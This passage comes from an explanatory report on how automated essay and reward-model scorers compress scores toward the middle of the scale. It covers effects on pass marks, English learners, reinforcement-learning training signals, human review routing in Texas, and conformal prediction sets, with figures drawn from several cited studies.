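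With GPT-4o-mini and 200 rated essays, this method reached a QWK of 0.708. Asking the same model for a single overall score gave 0.458, and applying the same regression and percentile matching to that score raised QWK only to 0.541. When Hong and colleagues kept the checklist but left out percentile matching, QWK was 0.657, though the uncertainty in that figure is about as large as the drop from 0.708. Most of the improvement therefore came from better information about the essays. The checklist did not help on a set of rated summaries with 100 examples for correction, where the corrected single score had a QWK of 0.374 and the checklist method 0.339.

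## What does the bias do to decisions, and does sending doubtful cases to a person help?

Mid-range bias changes few decisions when the pass mark is near the average score. When the mark is near either end of the scale, the bias can make the scorer miss most of the people the mark is meant to identify. Sending doubtful work to human raters recovers some of them, but when a scorer gives a 5 to an essay worth a 6, its confidence may be about the same as usual, so the essay may not be sent.

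### One scorer at three marks

Suppose each of the 1,000 essays in the ASAP 2.0 sample comes from a different student. Their school gives extra help to students who score 1, passes those who score 3 or more, and offers an advanced class to those who score 5 or more. The school scores the essays with the conditional-mean scorer from the earlier worked example and rounds the output to whole scores.

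| Decision | Human raters choose | Scorer chooses | Both choose | Both choose, after moving the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra help (1) | 79 | 37 | 24 (30%) | 40 (51%) |
| Pass (3 or more) | 654 | 698 | 583 (89%) | 560 (86%) |
| Advanced class (5 or more) | 72 | 32 | 24 (33%) | 41 (57%) |

The pass mark is near the mean of 2.94, where the pull is weakest. The scorer still puts 186 students on the wrong side of it, because many essays lie close to the mark and the scorer often confuses 2s with 3s. Of these students, 71 should have passed and 115 should have failed. At the advanced mark, 48 of the 72 strongest writers lose a place and only 8 other students gain one.

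For the last column, the school moves each mark on the scorer's scale until the scorer chooses as many students as the human raters do. This is a simple form of the calibration described earlier. It lowers the advanced mark from 4.5 to 4.16 and raises the mark for extra help from 1.5 to 1.79. With the new advanced mark, the scorer finds 17 more of the strong writers but still misses the other 31 because of noise. Moving the pass mark from 2.5 to 2.6 leaves the number of wrong decisions almost unchanged, at 187.

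The loss grows quickly as the cutoff moves away from the average. If human and model scores both follow bell curves with the same mean, a cutoff z human standard deviations from the mean is z/(spread ratio) model standard deviations from it. A cutoff two human standard deviations above the mean selects 2.3% of people by human scores. By model scores, it selects 0.5% if the spread ratio is 0.77, and 0.06% if the ratio is 0.62, the median among the prompted models that Rangel and Davalos tested.

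### Adding up several tasks

Many exams average scores over several tasks, which cancels some of the random error. Averaging does not reduce the pull toward the middle, because that bias lowers a strong student's score on every task.

In the worked example, the scorer gives essays that deserve a 5 an average of 4.18, with a random error of about 0.52 per essay. If all of a student's essays deserve a 5, the chance that their average score reaches 4.5 is 27% with one essay, 11% with four and 3% with nine. Adding essays reduces the random error but not the bias toward the middle of the scale, so a longer exam is more likely to reject this student.

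The exam can avoid this by fitting the scale to the total score. Four essays carry more information than one, and in this example the R² rises from 0.60 to 0.86 if a student's essays all deserve the same score. The best prediction from the total would therefore be about 1.4 times as far from the mean as the total itself. If a programme instead adds up scores that were shrunk separately for each task, the total is pulled toward the mean as strongly as the separate scores are.

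### English learners

The bias may harm some groups more than others. A scorer can learn to recognise features common in the writing of students still learning English. If those students have lower scores on average, the scorer may pull each answer's score toward the average of the writer's own group instead of the overall average. A strong English learner would then lose more points than an equally strong native speaker.

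In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how the share of English learners in the training data affects scores. They used 21 questions from California's grade 8 science test, each marked from 0 to 2. For each question, they fine-tuned the language model BERT on four equally sized sets of answers: one from English learners only, one from other students only, one with the natural mix (about 15% English learners) and one with equal numbers of both. They compared the gap between the two groups' average scores from the model with the same gap in the human scores.

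The choice of training set mattered most for the ten questions with the least data, which each had about 200 answers from English learners. The median human gap on these questions was 0.49 points.

| Training answers | Median accuracy | Median gap in model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | 76% | 0.47 |
| Equal numbers | 76% | 0.37 |
| Other students only | 74% | 0.43 |
| English learners only | 54% | 0.14 |

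Guo and colleagues could not tell whether a smaller gap between group averages meant less bias, because squeezing all scores together also narrows the gap. On at least one question, the model trained only on English learners produced a gap of exactly zero, as would a model that gave every answer the same score.

For the 11 questions with more data, Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between human and model gaps and concluded that large training sets prevent distortion. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because five of the 11 questions formed a separate group. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test they used cannot produce a p-value below 0.06 from five pairs, so no distortion in that group, however large, could have produced a significant result.

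Texas has a much larger sample of essays. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* compares the state's scoring engine with human raters on a random sample of responses, 23% of them from emergent bilingual students, the state's term for English learners. On essays, the engine's average scores for this group were within 0.04 standard deviations of the raters' averages, and its scores agreed with the raters' about as well as they did for other groups.

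Neither study reports errors for English learners at each score level, and a scorer can get group averages right while scoring strong learners too low. Suppose a scorer has an R² of 0.6 within each group and pulls answers toward their group's average. With a gap of 0.49 points between the groups' average human scores, an English learner's answer would score 0.20 points lower than an equally good answer from the other group, yet each group's average would be exactly right. This is an inference from the shrinkage formula. It would fit Gayed's finding that the TOEFL scorer gave East Asian writers lower scores than European writers in the same band, though that result could have other causes.

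### When the scores train another model

Developers also use learned scorers to train other models. In reinforcement learning, a scorer called a reward model rates a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Mid-range bias could matter here because training keeps moving outputs toward the top of the scale, where the scorer often has the fewest examples to learn from.

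Uniform compression should do little harm. Common training methods subtract the average reward of a group of outputs and divide by their standard deviation, so halving every distance from the mean changes nothing. The harm comes when the scorer cannot tell good outputs from excellent ones. Tied scores give training no direction, and dividing by a very small spread magnifies random differences. For example, GPT-5 could not tell the 4s from the 5s among the clock drawings.

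Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RewardVerse*, measured how well a prompted model tells AI-generated videos apart. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model, rated 240 videos from 1 to 5. Its average was 4.75, against 3.65 for human raters, and it gave both videos the same score in 182 of 240 pairs. Its scores were bunched near the top of the scale rather than in the middle. Scores from Google's larger Gemini-3.1-Pro did not bunch together and had a standard deviation of 1.50.

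Replacing Qwen's written score with an average of the five ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, removed all but one of its ties and put 79.5% of the video pairs in the right order. Adding a rubric then raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.26 to 0.47, but the share of pairs in the right order fell to 75.4%.

Tang and colleagues argue that collapsed scores give reinforcement learning almost no signal. Training a video generator with their own reward model raised its imaging-quality score from 0.640 to 0.653, compared with 0.648 using a rival reward model, but the two reward models differ in much more than spread. They did not compare identical generators trained on collapsed and well-spread scores.

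Reward models trained on people's choices between two answers may not have mid-range bias, since choices involve no scale with a rarely used top level. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten such models by having each one score every entry in its vocabulary as the answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word.

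All ten sets of scores had a longer tail at the top than at the bottom. In eight models, scores rose faster with a word's positivity among positive words than among negative ones. These models therefore drew finer distinctions near the top, the opposite of what a compressed scorer would do. But one-word answers differ greatly from essays or computer code, so we can only infer whether the models can tell a good long answer from an excellent one.

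### Sending the predicted extremes to a person

Testing programmes can have people score some of the responses. Choosing those that the automated scorer places at the ends of the scale, because those scores have the largest consequences, misses most of the truly extreme responses. A scorer with mid-range bias has already moved them toward the middle.

In the ASAP 2.0 example, people who checked every essay the scorer gave a 5 or 6 would read 32 essays and find 24 of the 72 that deserve those scores. To find 66 of the 72, they would have to read every essay scored 4 or more, which is 245 of the 1,000. Finding the same share of the essays that deserve a 1 would mean reading another 302.

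Singla, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems*, compared three ways to choose which responses people should score in language tests where each candidate gives several. When people could score 30% of the responses, choosing at random raised the accuracy of candidates' overall levels by an average of 8.6 percentage points. Choosing the responses most likely to be scored wrongly raised it by 12.2 points, and choosing those most likely to change the candidate's overall level by 19.8.

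The second method gives the same uncertainty to every response with the same predicted level, so a brilliant response is unlikely to reach a person if the scorer places it at a level it usually gets right. The third method also uses the candidate's other responses, so it can flag one whose score doesn't fit the rest. It would probably not help a strong candidate if the scorer marked all of their responses too low. The gains are calculated as if the human score were always correct, which makes sending work to a person look better than it is.

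### Confidence-based routing in Texas

Another approach is to send a person the responses on which the scorer is least confident. For the classifier in the worked example, confidence is the probability of the level it chooses. An essay whose signal is exactly 6 gets a 5 with 55% confidence, and an ordinary essay with a signal of 3 gets a 3 with 59%. Confidence is lowest where two levels are about equally likely, which happens all along the scale. Sending the least confident 10% of essays would catch about 11% of the 6s and about 3% of the 1s. This is about as good as sending essays at random for the 6s, and worse for the 1s.

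Texas used confidence-based routing in its spring 2024 reading and writing tests, which produced 9,690,388 written responses. The engine scored all of them. A statistical model then predicted from the engine's output whether each score would match a human one, and the programme sent responses below the 10th percentile for confidence to people. Two versions of the engine each flagged about 10% of responses, so 16.4% in total went to people for low confidence. Another 9.6% went to people at random and 2.3% because they looked unusual. People determined 28.2% of the final scores, and the engine determined the rest.

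Each essay received one mark for ideas (0 to 6) and one for conventions such as grammar (0 to 4), and each mark is the sum of two raters' scores. The table shows the Texas Education Agency's figures, averaged over the eight essay questions. It leaves out the roughly 10% of essays that got an automatic zero, for example because they had fewer than nine words or mostly copied the passage.

| Share of essays with: | Ideas 0 | Ideas 6 | Conventions 0 | Conventions 4 |
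|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, raters | 28.6% | 8.5% | 34.3% | 22.6% |
| Random sample, engine | 24.6% | 8.4% | 32.4% | 20.4% |
| Low confidence, raters | 17.0% | 3.0% | 21.4% | 15.6% |
| Low confidence, engine | 5.8% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 5.8% |
| Final scores, all essays | 27.3% | 8.9% | 34.4% | 22.8% |

On low-confidence essays, raters gave extreme marks far more often than the engine did. The spread ratio on these essays ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 across the 16 combinations of question and mark, with a median of 0.80, compared with 0.98 on the random sample. Sending these essays to raters therefore restored many extreme scores. Part of the difference comes from how the essays were selected, because the engine seldom has low confidence when it gives an extreme mark.

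The way the engine adds marks may also contribute. It has two models, one for each rater, and picks the most probable total. If each model gives an essay a 60% chance of a 3 for ideas and a 40% chance of a 2, the total has a 36% chance of being 6 and a 48% chance of being 5, so the engine picks 5. When both models give the same chance of a 3, the engine picks 6 only if that chance is above two thirds.

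Essays at the extremes were still less likely than others to be sent to a person because of low confidence. By the averages in the table, low confidence sent about 19% of all essays to a person but only about 7% of those that deserve a 6 for ideas, in line with the calculation for ASAP 2.0. The engine had often misscored the essays sent this way. The final scores closed about two thirds of the gap in the share of zeros for ideas and the whole gap in the share of top marks for conventions, but the shares can match without the right students getting those marks.

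Human scores on doubtful work are also less reliable. On short answers that the engine scored with low confidence, two raters agreed exactly 79% of the time, and the engine agreed with the final human score 72% of the time. On randomly chosen answers, the figures were 85% and 87%. People score the low-confidence answers better than the engine does, but not by much.

### Sets of plausible scores

Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible scores instead of one. A developer takes a calibration set of human-scored essays that the scorer did not train on, and looks up the probability that the scorer gave to each essay's true score. The developer then finds the threshold that 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new essay, the set C(x) contains every score whose probability reaches the threshold. If new essays resemble the calibration essays, the human score y lies in the set at least 90%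 of the time:

Pr[y ∈ C(x)] ≥ 1 − α, with α = 0.1

Karim, Wang and Yuan (2025), in *Beyond the Score*, applied this method to fine-tuned language models on three essay collections. On one ASAP question with 11 possible scores, Llama-3 8B matched the human score exactly on 54% of essays. Its sets contained 2.8 scores on average and included the human score 91% of the time. On TOEFL essays, which have three bands, the sets averaged 1.3 bands and included the human band 89% of the time. Across all models and collections, the sets included the human score 88% to 95% of the time. Karim and colleagues suggest sending essays with larger sets to a person. On an 11-point scale, that would probably mean most essays.

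The guarantee holds on average across all essays, so the hit rate can be much lower at rare scores. In the ASAP 2.0 sample, 1s and 6s make up 8.9% of the essays. A method that never included a 1 or a 6 in its sets, but always included the right score for the other essays, would have a hit rate of 91%.

The classifier in the worked example shows a less extreme version. With a threshold that gives an overall hit rate of 90%, the rates at each level are:

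| Human score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score is in the set | 75% | 92% | 96% | 89% | 73% | 53% |

Nearly half the essays that deserve a 6 get a set without a 6 in it. If that set contains only one score, the programme would treat the essay as a safe case and never show it to a person.

In speech scoring, Parikh and colleagues put conformal intervals around the scores for speechocean762, also aiming for 90%. For accuracy, the interval included the score of at least one of the five raters on 94% of recordings, at least three on 60%, and all five on 7%. For fluency, it included at least three on only 34%. They don't report hit rates by score level. The width of each interval depends on the model's estimate of its uncertainty, which it also learned mainly from common scores.

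A developer can set a separate threshold for each level, using only calibration essays with that human score, so that the 90% guarantee holds at every level. In the worked example, including a 6 in the sets of 90% of the essays that deserve one means adding it whenever the chance of a 6 is at least 2%. This raises the number of sets containing a 6 from about 17 to 80 per 1,000 essays, though only ten of the 1,000 deserve one. Nine of those ten are among the 80. A 90% threshold also needs at least nine calibration essays at each level. If ten in every 1,000 essays are 6s, a random sample needs about 900 human-scored essays to include nine.
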